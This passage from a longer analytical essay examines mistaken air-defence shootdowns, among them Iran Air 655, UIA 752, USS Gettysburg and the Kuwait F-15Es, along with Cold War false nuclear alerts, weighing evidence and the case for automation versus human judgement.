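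The captain had permission to fire at 20 miles after warning the aircraft, but he held fire, partly because the ship had detected no radar emissions from it. This gave the crew about another minute and a half to correct the mistake, but the reports reaching the captain got worse during that time.

### A design that let the crew misread correct data

Human factors is the study of how well equipment suits the people who use it. From this point of view, holding the right altitude does not clear Aegis, because the system's purpose was to get that altitude to the person deciding whether to fire. Dotterway identifies the main failure as a lack of negative feedback, meaning signals that correct an error before it grows. The computer changed a track's number without any alert to its users. The range gate stayed behind with no warning. When the supposed F-14 climbed, nothing on the large screens contradicted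 the spoken reports that it was descending.

Fogarty and Crowe both said that the system had performed as designed, but both wanted to change the design. Fogarty recommended allowing the large screens to show altitude and making the range gate follow the selected aircraft. After visiting a mock-up of the system with the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, Crowe concluded that a captain needed some way to separate crucial information from the rest, and suggested showing the words "ascending" or "descending". Fogarty also asked the Navy to find out why the internal voice circuit had degraded under heavy use that morning.

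The official reply was that the crew could have read the display they had. Operators on Sides, a less advanced ship, saw the same aircraft climbing. One recalled calling it a regular airline flight, and another remembered shouting about a commercial aircraft. This shows that the available data were good enough to identify a climbing aircraft. It is a weaker defence of the display, because a warship's equipment has to work for a frightened crew, and the operators on Sides were not fighting speedboats and did not think the aircraft was coming for them.

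Better displays would have solved only part of the problem. A clear "ascending" label would have removed one false sign, but the crew would still have had to judge the type of aircraft from a radar that did not show even its size.

The crew's training had not prepared them to tell an airliner from an enemy aircraft. In an exercise off the Philippines in May, they defended Vincennes against 17 aircraft, which they had to pick out among other air traffic. They did this mainly with encrypted IFF, which does not help distinguish airliners from enemies. Fogarty wanted future exercises to include target drones that flew like airliners and used the proper civil codes.

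Crist thought a change to the watch had also, in effect, denied Captain Rogers a second check on what the operators were telling him. Rogers had moved his best air-defence officer to a seat beside him, where the officer also had to talk to headquarters by radio. The person who took over coordinating the ship's air defence had not finished qualifying for the post, and in the last minute he repeatedly pressed the wrong buttons when the system asked him to select a weapon. Crist did not blame Rogers for failing to foresee the problem.

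### The captain's earlier choices

Other critics look at why the ship was there. Cox writes that Vincennes had a reputation as a "robo-cruiser", partly because of how aggressively Rogers handled it, and that Rogers repeatedly asked for a more active role than air defence. In Cox's account, Rogers took the ship 50 miles from its station that morning before the commander of the destroyer squadron countermanded the move. When the helicopter crew reported gunfire, Rogers turned back at full speed and entered Iranian waters. Cox thinks the boats had fired only a short burst, probably as a warning, and says they were not attacking merchant ships at the time.

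Fogarty's account is more favourable to Rogers. The squadron commander had sent Vincennes north to investigate a possible attack on a merchant ship, and the boats later turned towards the American ships. The rules allowed a captain to pursue attackers into Iranian waters if they remained an immediate threat. Rogers said he had been ready to break off until the boats closed in. Rear Admiral Anthony Less, the task force commander, had also given him permission to fire on the boats, although Cox adds that Less did not know the ship was in Iranian waters. Crowe told the press that Vincennes had been in international waters, and later admitted this was wrong.

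Commander David Carlson, the captain of Sides, is the most important witness against the idea that anyone would have made the same mistake. According to Cox, Carlson ordered a radio warning and pointed his missile radar at the aircraft, since a fighter pilot would probably have noticed the beam and reacted. The aircraft did not respond, kept climbing and showed no sign of an F-14's radar, so Carlson judged it to be an airliner. He did not tell Vincennes because he assumed that its better radar gave Rogers more information.

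The 1988 evidence is less clear about Carlson's reasoning. Fogarty's report describes how someone whose name has been removed, possibly Carlson, judged the aircraft no threat to Sides. His reasons included an F-14's ability to attack ships. That explains why he might not fear an F-14, but it doesn't show that he had ruled one out. Carlson may have held the two views at different times, or Cox may have simplified a judgement that became firmer in hindsight.

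Either way, control between the ships failed. Vincennes had taken command of Sides at 10:21, about the time that sailors on Sides were identifying the aircraft as an airliner. Rogers now had authority over people who could have corrected him, but nobody reported their conclusion to him. Carlson's trust in Aegis resembles automation bias, although he could not see the system's screens himself. He deferred to it when the crew using it had stopped following its data.

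The case against Rogers is strongest on his decisions before 10:17, which he had more time to make. Without a gun battle, he could also have given the aircraft his full attention. But nobody could have known that chasing the boats would put the ship under a delayed airliner, and a cautious captain escorting tankers in the strait might have faced the same aircraft under the same rules.

### Iran's charge that the act was deliberate

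Cox writes that Iranians still believe the Americans shot down the airliner on purpose and that doing so was a war crime. The charge is understandable. One of the most advanced air-defence ships in the world had the airliner's correct code and altitude in its computers. The airliner was on a published route, the ship was in Iranian waters, and American officials gave false information about where the ship had been. The Navy later awarded Rogers the Legion of Merit for his tour of duty.

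Recordings from before the launch are the best evidence against the claim that the officers knowingly killed the passengers. At 10:20 Vincennes reported an approaching F-14 to headquarters, and at 10:22 it addressed a warning to an "Iranian F-14". After the shot it reported having downed a fighter. If the officers had known it was an airliner, they would have had to fake the mistake as events unfolded and keep up the pretence on several radio circuits during a battle. Rogers also let the aircraft come 10 miles closer than he needed to.

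This evidence refutes the claim that the Americans deliberately attacked an airliner, but it leaves open whether they were reckless. Crowe put the principal responsibility on Iran for starting the fight at sea and letting an airliner fly into it. Yet the ships had opened fire only four minutes before the airliner took off, and Iranian controllers may not have known about the fighting. Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice in 1989. The two governments settled in 1996, before the court ruled on fault.

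### The Navy's research on decisions under stress

Fogarty recommended a study of stress on crews who run complicated combat systems, and suggested using psychological profiles to select them. Crist wanted to use simulated battles to measure how people performed under peak load. In 1990 the Navy began the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) research programme.

The researchers found that experienced officers rarely compared options. They usually recognised a situation as a familiar type and acted on that, or built a story that connected the facts. This is quick and often works well, but an officer who has settled on the wrong story can hold on to it despite a good deal of contrary evidence. The programme's designers therefore tried a display that showed an aircraft's past movements and the evidence for and against its being a threat. In simulations, officers using it kept better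 track of the important contacts.

The programme also trained teams. Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty reported in *Adaptive Team Coordination* (1999) that naval teams performed better in simulated battles after learning to recognise rising stress and change how they communicated. Janis Cannon-Bowers and Eduardo Salas collected much of the programme's work in *Making Decisions Under Stress* (1998). These results support the view that crews can improve and that design and training are both part of the remedy. But the experiments, like those on automation bias, put nobody in danger, so they cannot show that a better-trained crew would have held fire on 3 July.

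### Full authority, partial control

Rogers had more authority than anyone in the other cases. He could fire, wait or refuse, and he turned the firing key himself. On the Vincennes, the crew misidentified the aircraft, whereas Patriot's computer misidentified the Tornado in 2003. Information that could have cast doubt on the crew's identification was available a few feet from the captain's chair.

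Rogers had much less practical control than authority. He had about three minutes and forty seconds between first hearing of the aircraft and deciding to fire, and he spent most of that time dealing with the boats. Crist estimated that he had less than a minute for the final decision. Rogers relied on spoken summaries from a team he trusted, and when several people repeated the same error, it sounded like agreement. He could have asked someone to read the altitude again, but nothing he heard gave him a reason to, and Crowe thought that no captain could double-check every report in a battle.

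The officer beside him was in a better position to correct the false report of a descent. He had the correct altitude on his console, knew how to read it and had the captain's confidence, and he could have checked the display in a second or two. If anyone had practical control over the report, he did. Whether correcting it would have saved the airliner depends on what Rogers would have done with the correct altitude, and Crist and Crowe disagreed about that.

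## Whether more human control would have helped: the shootdowns of 2020, 2024 and 2026

A stronger human role prevents mistaken shootdowns only if people can recognise mistakes that the machine would miss. In Tehran in 2020 and over the Red Sea in 2024, people decided to fire on civil or friendly aircraft, and unnamed officials say that a pilot did the same over Kuwait in 2026. The Tehran and Red Sea cases are weak evidence for leaving more of the decision to computers, because an automatic weapon would have relied on the same equipment as the people who fired, and that equipment showed the aircraft in the wrong place or failed to identify it.

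### A misaligned launcher in Tehran

Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 took off from Tehran for Kyiv soon after six in the morning on 8 January 2020. Less than three minutes later, an Iranian air-defence unit hit the Boeing 737 with a missile and then fired another. All 176 people on board died. A few hours earlier, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at American bases in Iraq in revenge for the killing of General Qasem Soleimani. Its forces expected the United States to strike back, but the authorities had left the airspace open to airliners.

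Iranian officials denied for three days that a missile had hit the aircraft. Amir Ali Hajizadeh, head of the Revolutionary Guards' aerospace force, then said that the operator had mistaken the aircraft for a cruise missile, could not reach his superiors and had ten seconds to decide.

Iran's Aircraft Accident Investigation Board gave a fuller account in its final report, published in March 2021. The weapon was a Tor-M1, a Russian short-range system that carries its radar and missiles on one vehicle. The crew had moved the vehicle and not realigned the system with north, so the display showed every object more than 100 degrees away from its true direction. The airliner was approaching from the south-east, the direction of the airport, but on the operator's screen it appeared to come from the south-west.

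The operator tried to report the object to a coordination centre, but the message did not get through. He had orders to hold fire if he could not reach the centre. He fired less than a minute after detecting the aircraft, and again about half a minute later, when it stayed on course.

Canada, which had lost many citizens and residents, appointed its own forensic team. In June 2021 the team reported that it had found no evidence of premeditation and that the operator had probably acted on his own. Its report differed from Iran's mainly on responsibility. The Iranian board concentrated on the errors in the missile unit, while the Canadian team put much of the blame on senior civil and military officials who had let airliners fly near missile crews on high alert. The team also complained that Iran had never properly explained why the launcher was misaligned, why the link failed or why the operator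 disobeyed his orders. Neither group was well placed to find out, because the Iranian board was a civil body that depended on the armed forces for its account of the launch, and the Canadians had no access to the missile crew.

In April 2023 an Iranian court sentenced ten members of the armed forces over the shootdown and gave the battery's commander the longest term. The sentences are closer to the findings of the Iranian board, which emphasised the unit, than to the Canadian findings, which emphasised the officials above it.

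The operator had very little time on either account, but the rule for a lost link required him only to wait, not to judge what the object was. Waiting would have been hard if he believed a cruise missile was coming, since people might have died if he was right. The rule left the decision to better-informed people at the coordination centre, but it failed because he could launch without them, so giving him more freedom would not have protected the airliner.

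The airliner was also broadcasting its position, and the public website Flightradar24 received the signal until about the time the first missile exploded. A civil receiver in the vehicle could have warned the crew that an airliner was nearby. But because of the misalignment, the receiver would have placed the airliner in a different direction from the object on the radar, and the operator might have concluded that there were two aircraft. To find the mistake, he would also have had to notice that his radar showed nothing where the receiver placed the airliner.

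### USS Gettysburg and the returning jets

Early on 22 December 2024, local time, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at F/A-18 jets returning to the carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed a jet, whose two crew members ejected safely, and the other narrowly missed. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that had been attacking ships in the area. A year later the Navy released a redacted report of its investigation. According to *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025), the investigators considered the shootdown entirely avoidable.

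The cruiser Gettysburg was responsible for the carrier group's air defence but had sailed with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) adds that a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day exercise with the group to two days. Nobody from the cruiser helped plan that night's strikes on Yemen, and members of its watch team did not understand when the strikes would happen or how the aircraft would return. The captain, Justin Hodges, was surprised when commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the group against drones and missiles, and he called his superiors to express concern.

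The crew's two main ways of recognising a friendly jet were unreliable. Link 16, a radio network that automatically shares the positions of ships and aircraft, was down for about three hours that evening. The cruiser's IFF equipment had been failing intermittently for weeks. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes faults in which the screen showed replies that were out of date or did not match the tracks from a network that pools the ships' radar data.

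As the jets came back, a new watch was taking over in the combat information center. A helicopter was landing on the cruiser, so the crew had to reduce the main radar's coverage. The IFF system malfunctioned again, and so did the radar of the early-warning plane overhead. The new watch did not know about the IFF fault, and people on the ship believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. The jets appeared on their screens as unknown contacts. An unknown contact flying towards the ships after a missile attack looks like another missile to an operator who assumes that IFF is working.

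Gettysburg launched both missiles within about a minute. The pilot of the first jet thought the missile was chasing a drone until it turned towards him. On the carrier, the strike group's legal officer noticed friendly symbols on a track that others had identified as a missile, and someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." According to Seck, the battle watch captain, who was overseeing the fight for the strike group, gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. A quicker order would probably have come too late to save the first jet. The timing mattered more for a third jet, which the cruiser's crew had also targeted but not fired at.

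Accounts differ about the missile that missed. AP reports that the ship stopped it shortly before impact, while The Washington Times (2025) reports that it deactivated. The jet's crew said they outran it with the afterburners on. They described seeing its motor burn out, feeling the aircraft shake as it passed one or two plane lengths behind them, and watching it explode in the water. Someone on the cruiser may have cut off the missile's guidance while the pilot was evading it, but the aircrew could not have seen that. If nobody did, the jet survived because of its pilot and some luck, and the cruiser's crew never corrected their own mistake.

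### People who recognised the jets

The most detailed account of who doubted the threat comes from Kevin Eyer, a retired Navy captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers. Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, which he wrote months before the Navy released its investigation, does not name his sources. By his account, one operator on Gettysburg received a valid encrypted IFF reply from the jet. The crew then reduced the radar coverage for the helicopter and lost track of the jet, and when it reappeared, someone identified it as an incoming missile. Another operator recognised the jet from its radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the message got stuck in the computer. On the carrier, a woman announced over the air-defence circuit that the jet was friendly, but not forcefully enough for anyone to act on it.

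If Eyer is right, at least two people in the cruiser's crew had the correct answer and neither got it to the captain. Some of the Navy's findings are consistent with this. According to The Washington Times, investigators wrote that "multiple data points" should have shown that the aircraft were friendly. TWZ reports that people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists as causes a lack of "forceful backup" (the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague is about to make a mistake), poor cohesion in the group and too little joint training.

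Eyer also writes that the crew were following a rule that, with the group under attack, the defending ships had to destroy anything they had not positively identified as friendly. Vincennes had a similar rule in 1988 for unidentified aircraft from Iran. Such a rule protects well against a missile, but it makes every friendly pilot's safety depend on the identification equipment. That equipment failed on Gettysburg, so under the rule the Navy's own jets became targets.

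### The verdict on the captain

The investigators concluded that Hodges's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent" given all the information available to him. They found that he had low situational awareness (a poor grasp of what was happening around the ship) and that his team could not help him regain it. They added that earlier decisions, some of them beyond his control, had limited his choices, and that people at several levels could have prevented the shootdown. Breaking Defense (2025) and AP report that the investigators faulted the crew for relying too heavily on the ship's technology.

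Fatigue was a lesser finding. Business Insider, which reviewed the investigation before its release, reports that tiredness may have played a role. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that investigators thought physical and psychological factors may have made it harder for the watch to understand what was happening.

The investigators found fault well beyond the cruiser. They thought the admiral commanding the strike group should have stopped the shot at the second jet. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, a more senior commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk from the group's faulty equipment and limited proficiency. Hodges left the ship in January 2025. Accounts differ on whether he was dismissed or had finished a normal two-year tour, and the Navy removed names and punishments from the public version of the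 report.

The investigators found that the captain could have understood the problems with his equipment and crew beforehand and reduced them, which partly answers the objection that it is unfair to blame him for acting on what his team told him. He therefore had a better chance to exercise control in the days before the launch, when he could have made sure that every watch knew IFF was failing, than in the minute of the launch itself.

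### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

On the morning of 2 March 2026, the third day of the American war with Iran, three US Air Force F-15Es went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected safely. US Central Command said that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot them down by mistake during an Iranian attack (Schogol, *3 F-15s crash in Kuwait in possible ‘friendly fire’ incident*). That phrase could refer to missile batteries or to fighters.

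The Wall Street Journal soon reported that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles at the American jets. Its report, summarised in Ukrainska Pravda's *Kuwaiti pilot accidentally downs three US F-15s over Kuwait* (2026), relied on three people familiar with early accounts of the incident. One said that an Iranian drone had recently hit an operations centre at a Kuwaiti port, killing six American service members, and that Kuwaiti officials were on edge. Sources for Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* also suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18. Central Command declined to comment because the investigation was under way.

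Other evidence is suggestive but weak. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* describes an unverified video that appears to show a fighter firing what was probably a heat-seeking missile, from close enough for the pilot to see the target. Janes, a defence publisher, reported that Iranian pilots claimed their raid on an American camp had confused the Kuwaitis into shooting down the F-15Es. Those pilots had an interest in taking some of the credit. Janes also called the Journal's claim about the Kuwaiti fighter uncorroborated.

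In September 2026, Valduga (2026) reported in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* that the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, had listed all three aircraft as friendly-fire losses. The listing confirms friendly fire but does not identify the weapon or explain the mistake. The investigation has not publicly established whether a computer labelled the jets as hostile, whether anyone tried IFF, or who gave permission to fire.

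Nothing established so far about the Kuwait shootdown supports a conclusion about AI or any other kind of automation, though the magazine New Lines published *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI* within days of it. Citing the Journal's report as proof that people are worse than machines would be just as premature.

### The case for more automation

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that machines might one day follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. A machine feels no fear or anger and need not protect its own life, so its designers can make it wait when a soldier would shoot. Arkin also thought designers could build machines that avoid the scenario fulfilment that Navy specialists suspected in the crew that shot down Iran Air flight 655.

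Flight 752 supports part of this argument. The operator broke a clear rule to hold fire. A lock that prevented any launch without a code from the coordination centre would have enforced that rule however frightened he was. Gettysburg's crew had fought off a real attack an hour earlier and expected more missiles. A program that assessed each track only by its recorded flight path might have been less affected by that attack.

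Arkin's point about self-sacrifice is weaker in air defence, though, because a battery or a cruiser protects other people as well as itself. Designers cannot make it wait without putting those people at risk. The carrier had thousands of sailors aboard, and a cruise missile could have reached it while a program designed to wait was still collecting evidence.

A more basic difficulty is that the argument treats automatic firing and automatic checking as one remedy. They would have had very different effects.

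| Change | Flight 752 | Gettysburg |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic firing with the same sensors | The battery would still have placed the airliner in the wrong direction | The ship would still have lacked reliable IFF and Link 16 data |
| Automatic checks on the equipment | Could have warned the crew about the wrong heading | Could have told the new watch that IFF was failing |
| A lock that needs approval from outside | Would have prevented a launch while the link was down | Might have helped, if the people on the carrier who recognised the jets had held the key |
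| A better-trained crew | Might have noticed the misalignment and obeyed the rule | Might have reported the faults and spoken up |

The shootdown by Gettysburg also raises doubts about automatic checks. According to Eyer, the ship's missile system already sent an encrypted IFF challenge automatically before every shot, and would not fire if it received a valid friendly reply. But he writes that the computer program connected to IFF had reached the ship with faults its crew didn't know about, and that valid replies, Link 16 position reports and messages about radar emissions could all get stuck in it. He concludes that these faults made the shootdown inevitable, although he also thinks an operator who spoke up could have averted it.

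Parts of his account have official support. A senior naval officer told reporters that the software problem with IFF affected other ships as well as cruisers, and the Navy spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis after the shootdown. An automatic block on firing at friendly aircraft is worth having, but it can make a crew less careful, because a crew that believes the system will never let them shoot a friendly jet has less reason to check for one. The investigators found that "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working contributed to the mistake.

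Better automation might therefore have saved both aircraft if it had checked the equipment or prevented a launch. Removing the person who approved the shot would not have corrected the launcher's heading or repaired the cruiser's IFF.

### The case that the crews lacked the conditions for judgement

On the other reading, people failed because nobody had given them what they needed to judge the aircraft. This fits the Tehran shootdown well. The operator had false information, no one to consult and less than a minute to decide. He had both the authority and the duty to hold fire, so these limits do not fully excuse him, but they make it unlikely that a more careful operator at the same console could have identified the aircraft.

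The reading fits Gettysburg less well. The investigators found that people on watch across the strike group had "sufficient information and the time required" to prevent the shootdown. If so, the crews had what they needed to judge well and did not use it. But they did not all see the same information. The legal officer on the carrier could see friendly symbols while Hodges's team saw unknown contacts. The finding therefore shows that the group as a whole could have had practical control, but it is weaker evidence that the captain had it in the last minute.

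It is harder to say which reading the evidence on training supports. The Navy counted Gettysburg's crew as qualified and certified the ship for deployment. Eyer writes that the ship had performed at a level that would once have counted as failure, and that the Navy sent it anyway because there were too few cruisers and carriers to meet demand. If he is right, the remedy is to give crews more time together before they deploy. Neither better software nor a stricter rule about human approval would do that. The Navy has since started 15 training initiatives while also repairing the software, so if there are fewer mistaken shots, it will not be clear which change worked.

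### The comparison that would decide

Investigators study cases in which someone destroyed an aircraft. They rarely study the ones in which a crew doubted a false label and held fire, because there is no wreck to explain. This selection makes human judgement look worse than it may be. Suppose that an automatic system would have fired at every aircraft it mislabelled, and that it would have made none of the mistakes that people began themselves. Then:

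extra mistaken shots without people = machine errors that people stopped − mistaken shots that people began

| Illustrative fleet | Machine errors that people stopped | Mistaken shots that people began | Effect of removing people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 2 fewer mistaken shots |
| B | 40 | 3 | 37 more mistaken shots |

Both fleets would have the same three investigations on file. Someone who read only those would think that people were equally dangerous in both fleets, although removing the people would help one and be disastrous for the other. A full comparison must also count the real attacks that people stopped too late or let through, since a crew that never fired would never shoot down a friendly aircraft.

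The missing number could be large. More than 30 American warships had taken part in the Red Sea fighting by the time the investigation came out, and the Houthis had tried to hit Navy forces more than 200 times before the shootdown. Friendly aircraft must have appeared on those ships' screens very often, and the crews nearly always left them alone. Most of those aircraft probably had working IFF and never looked like a threat, so they provide little evidence about judgement. The useful cases, which ships' logs might contain, are those in which the equipment gave wrong information or none and a person still held fire.

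Even then, researchers would have to look at why each aircraft survived. In February 2024 a German warship fired at an American Reaper drone by mistake, and Business Insider reports that the missiles missed because the ship's radar malfunctioned. The drone survived by luck, so it would be wrong to count this as a success for human control. The survival of Gettysburg's third target is evidence of good judgement if someone on the cruiser recognised the jet, but weak evidence if the crew stopped only because pilots were calling for help on the radio. In Tehran, other airliners left the same airport safely that morning, but these count as correct decisions by the missile crew only if it tracked them after moving the launcher.

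A fairer test would replay recorded tracks, including real missiles, friendly aircraft with broken IFF and airliners off their schedule. Some crews would see what Gettysburg's watch or the Tehran operator saw. Others would also get a warning about faulty equipment, a working link to someone with a separate radar picture, and enough time to use it. An automatic system would process the same tracks with each set of information. If the better-informed crews made few mistakes, the main problem was the conditions under which people had to judge. If they still fired at friendly aircraft that the automatic system left alone, and the system let no more real missiles through than they did, the case for automation would be much stronger. If the extra information helped both about equally, the choice between a person and a program would matter less than repairing the equipment that supplied their information.

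## What records and witnesses can establish, and why some cases stay disputed

People who disagree about these incidents are often answering different questions: what happened, what someone believed, or what would have happened if that person had acted differently. The data tapes from USS Vincennes establish that Iran Air flight 655 was climbing, but not what an operator thought he was reading. Neither the tapes nor the operator's testimony can establish whether the captain would have held fire if he had been told the aircraft was climbing.

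The hardest question is what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Historians can examine the orders in force, the crew's training and how the same organisation behaved in similar cases, but they can only estimate how likely an outcome was. The dispute over Stanislav Petrov therefore depends more on Soviet launch doctrine than on whether he told the truth.

### What each kind of source is good for

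| Source | Best evidence for | Typical error | Interest behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine recordings | Times, positions, switch settings | A faulty input goes into the record as fact | The owner decides what to release |
| Documents from the time | What the writer knew and thought that day | Haste, unchecked facts | Defending a department or winning an argument |
| Official inquiries | How recordings and testimony fit together | Hindsight, a narrow brief | Protecting the organisation or its leaders |
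| Later testimony | Thoughts and conversations nobody wrote down | Separate events merge in memory | Reputation, grievance |
| Retellings | How a story has spread | Doubts and qualifications drop out | Drama, a political cause |

The best source depends on the question. A recording is usually better evidence of an aircraft's height than anyone's memory. A note from the same day is better evidence of what an officer believed than a recording or a later interview, because the recording doesn't contain the belief and the officer already knows the outcome by the time of the interview.

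Documents from the time can be wrong. On 28 November 1979 the State Department briefed NATO allies on that month's false alert and told them that fighters had taken off because of an earlier alert. According to the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012), Scott Sagan found no earlier alert had occurred. The department was trying to reassure allies who were about to decide whether to accept new American missiles.

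Officials could also use similar alerts for opposite purposes. Defence secretary Harold Brown ended his report on the November alert with reassuring points to stress to Congress, the press and allies. William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, saw the alerts of June 1980 as an opportunity for reform. In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, he urged the White House to move away from war plans that depended on a response within minutes. Both men had good access to the facts, but each had a purpose in writing, so their statements about times and sensors deserve more trust than their conclusions about how safe the system was.

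The choice of investigators can also be political. Odom argued that the military could not be left to review the failures alone, and suggested that James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary, lead an outside commission. He wrote that one advantage would be keeping Schlesinger out of the public debate that summer. Senators Hart and Goldwater carried out their inquiry at the request of the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee (1980). They produced a classified and an unclassified report, so the public has only part of their evidence.

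### Odom's call on 3 October 1979

Odom's account of the conference call on 3 October 1979 is unusually good evidence because he wrote it the same day. The call concerned a missile that a West Coast radar had apparently detected. Odom told Brzezinski that the duty officer did not bring in more senior people because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted moment of impact was passing. Evidently nobody woke Brzezinski or the president. Odom added that the White House could have connected them "instantly", though they would have had only uncertain data.

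Odom had a reason to make the episode sound alarming. He was sending his account as background for another memo on the nuclear war plan, and that autumn he was arguing against the option to launch under attack. But officers at the Pentagon and NORAD were on the same call and could have contradicted an invented story. His memo is therefore strong evidence that the call took place and frightened him.

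It is not evidence of what the radar had detected. Two days later, Odom (1979), in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch*, reported that the cause was still undetermined. Investigators had found no malfunction, and a Soviet object falling out of orbit now looked less probable, partly because the software was supposed to distinguish such objects from missiles. Later accounts, such as a caption in the National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980*, name a space object as the cause without mentioning this doubt. Investigators may have settled the matter after 5 October, but a reader can't know that without their findings, however often the explanation is repeated.

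### Brzezinski's call about 2,200 missiles

The evidence for a more famous night call is much weaker. Robert Gates, who had worked on Brzezinski's staff, told the story in his 1996 memoir *From the Shadows*. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning and said that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski decided to wait for confirmation before calling President Carter. Odom rang back with a figure of 2,200. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call the president, Odom rang a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

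Gates introduced Brzezinski's story of the call with the words "As he recounted it to me", so the account is Gates's retelling of what Brzezinski remembered, published at least 15 years after the event. The passage the National Security Archive quoted in 2012 contains no date. The Archive placed the call on 9 November 1979, the night it assigned to the false alert caused by simulated data, and most retellings have followed the Archive.

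In 2020 the National Security Archive published a new edition of the documents, edited by William Burr. According to its headlines, NORAD concluded on 9 November 1979 that an attack was under way, eight minutes after screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles. The headlines also include Odom's comment on the conference call of 3 June 1980, "I Monitored the Call Last Night – Eerie", and Brown's warning to Carter that the situation was very serious. The 2012 headlines featured Brzezinski's call, but the 2020 headlines leave it out, without denying it or giving it another date.

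The redating appears in an essay by Daryl Kimball, an arms-control campaigner. Inter Press Service's version, *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019), dated the call to 9 November 1979. In March 2020 Kimball changed the date to 3 June 1980 in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* (Kimball, 2019) and added a note crediting documents that the Archive had just published. But he kept the explanation that simulation software had caused the alarm, which applies to the November incident.

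The 2020 headline about NORAD's conclusion also needs care because it appears to reverse the Air Force Historical Foundation's account, in which NORAD judged after the same eight minutes that *no* attack was under way.

Neither date fits every detail of Gates's story.

| Detail in the story | 9 November 1979 | 3 June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Three in the morning | Doubtful: the press reported an alert "yesterday morning" | Good: false displays began at 02:25 in Washington |
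| 250 missiles, then 2,200 | Poor: 1,400, and more than 200 from submarines | Good: 200, then 2,020 |
| Exercise data caused it | Good | Wrong: a faulty chip |
| Odom rings before anyone has ruled out an attack | Possible | Doubtful: NORAD had called the data false nine minutes before Odom's conference began |
| Other sensors show nothing | Good | Good |

The hour and the numbers fit June better, though "yesterday morning", the phrase in NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979), could at a stretch include three o'clock. However, the order of events is a serious problem for the June date. Odom wrote that the Pentagon alerted him at the threat assessment level, which was reached at 02:49 on 3 June. NORAD had dismissed the warning by then, so he should have had no reason to report an attack unless someone had called him earlier.

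Official procedure does not settle the date. A White House notification table, apparently drawn up for Brzezinski's staff, called for bringing in the national security adviser only at a missile attack conference, a level neither alert reached. But Odom could have called Brzezinski directly on another telephone.

His papers are also hard to interpret. Odom regularly wrote to Brzezinski about false alerts, usually the same day or the next, but he had no need to tell Brzezinski about a conversation they had just had, so the lack of a memo describing Brzezinski's call is weak evidence against it. The headline quotation from June, "I monitored the call last night", is more suggestive. It sounds like an update for someone who had slept through it, and if Odom wrote it to Brzezinski, it counts against a call to Brzezinski that night. The fact sheet on the June alert that Carter read two days later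 does not mention a call to Brzezinski, but it dealt with computers and aircraft, so the omission proves little.

The date of Brzezinski's call also affects how to read other evidence. In November 1979, Pentagon officials told reporters that the alert had not been urgent enough to notify senior officials. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to Carter about this, and Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed the complaint as the start of a propaganda campaign. In 2012 the Archive suspected that the Pentagon had kept quiet about the call to avoid frightening the public. If the call happened on another night, or never happened, the officials may have been telling the truth.

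Brzezinski or Gates most likely combined two alerts, taking the numbers and the hour from June and the cause from November. Gates knew the November alert well, since Odom's memo refers to Gates's draft of the reply to Brezhnev. Brzezinski may well have received a frightening call on one of those nights, but neither the date nor the sequence of three calls is proven.

Even if Gates had every detail right, he would have established only what Brzezinski believed and intended. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back, but the decision was Carter's, and nobody can know what Carter would have done. Later writers have gone further than Gates in several ways:

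- Kimball has Brzezinski preparing to recommend immediate nuclear retaliation. In the quoted passage, Gates wrote only that he intended to call the president.
- UPI (2019) moved three in the morning from Brzezinski's bedroom to NORAD, as the time when analysts there saw the missiles.
- Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII* has Carter himself alerted and given seven minutes to order a strike. Gates mentioned three to seven minutes as the time any president would have, and in his account nobody called Carter.
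- Outside the Beltway's *Dr. Brzezinski’s 3:00 AM Phone Call*, written when Brzezinski died, credits him with a part in averting disaster. He did wait for confirmation, but Odom's third call ended the alarm.

### The Moon over Thule

On 5 October 1960 a new American early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, picked up echoes from the Moon and generated a report of a missile attack. The main declassified source is a history that the Institute for Defense Analyses, a Pentagon-funded research centre, wrote in 1975. According to the National Security Archive's one-sentence summary, people quickly understood that the report was false. The history is a late source, but the institute was writing for officials and had little reason to make the story exciting.

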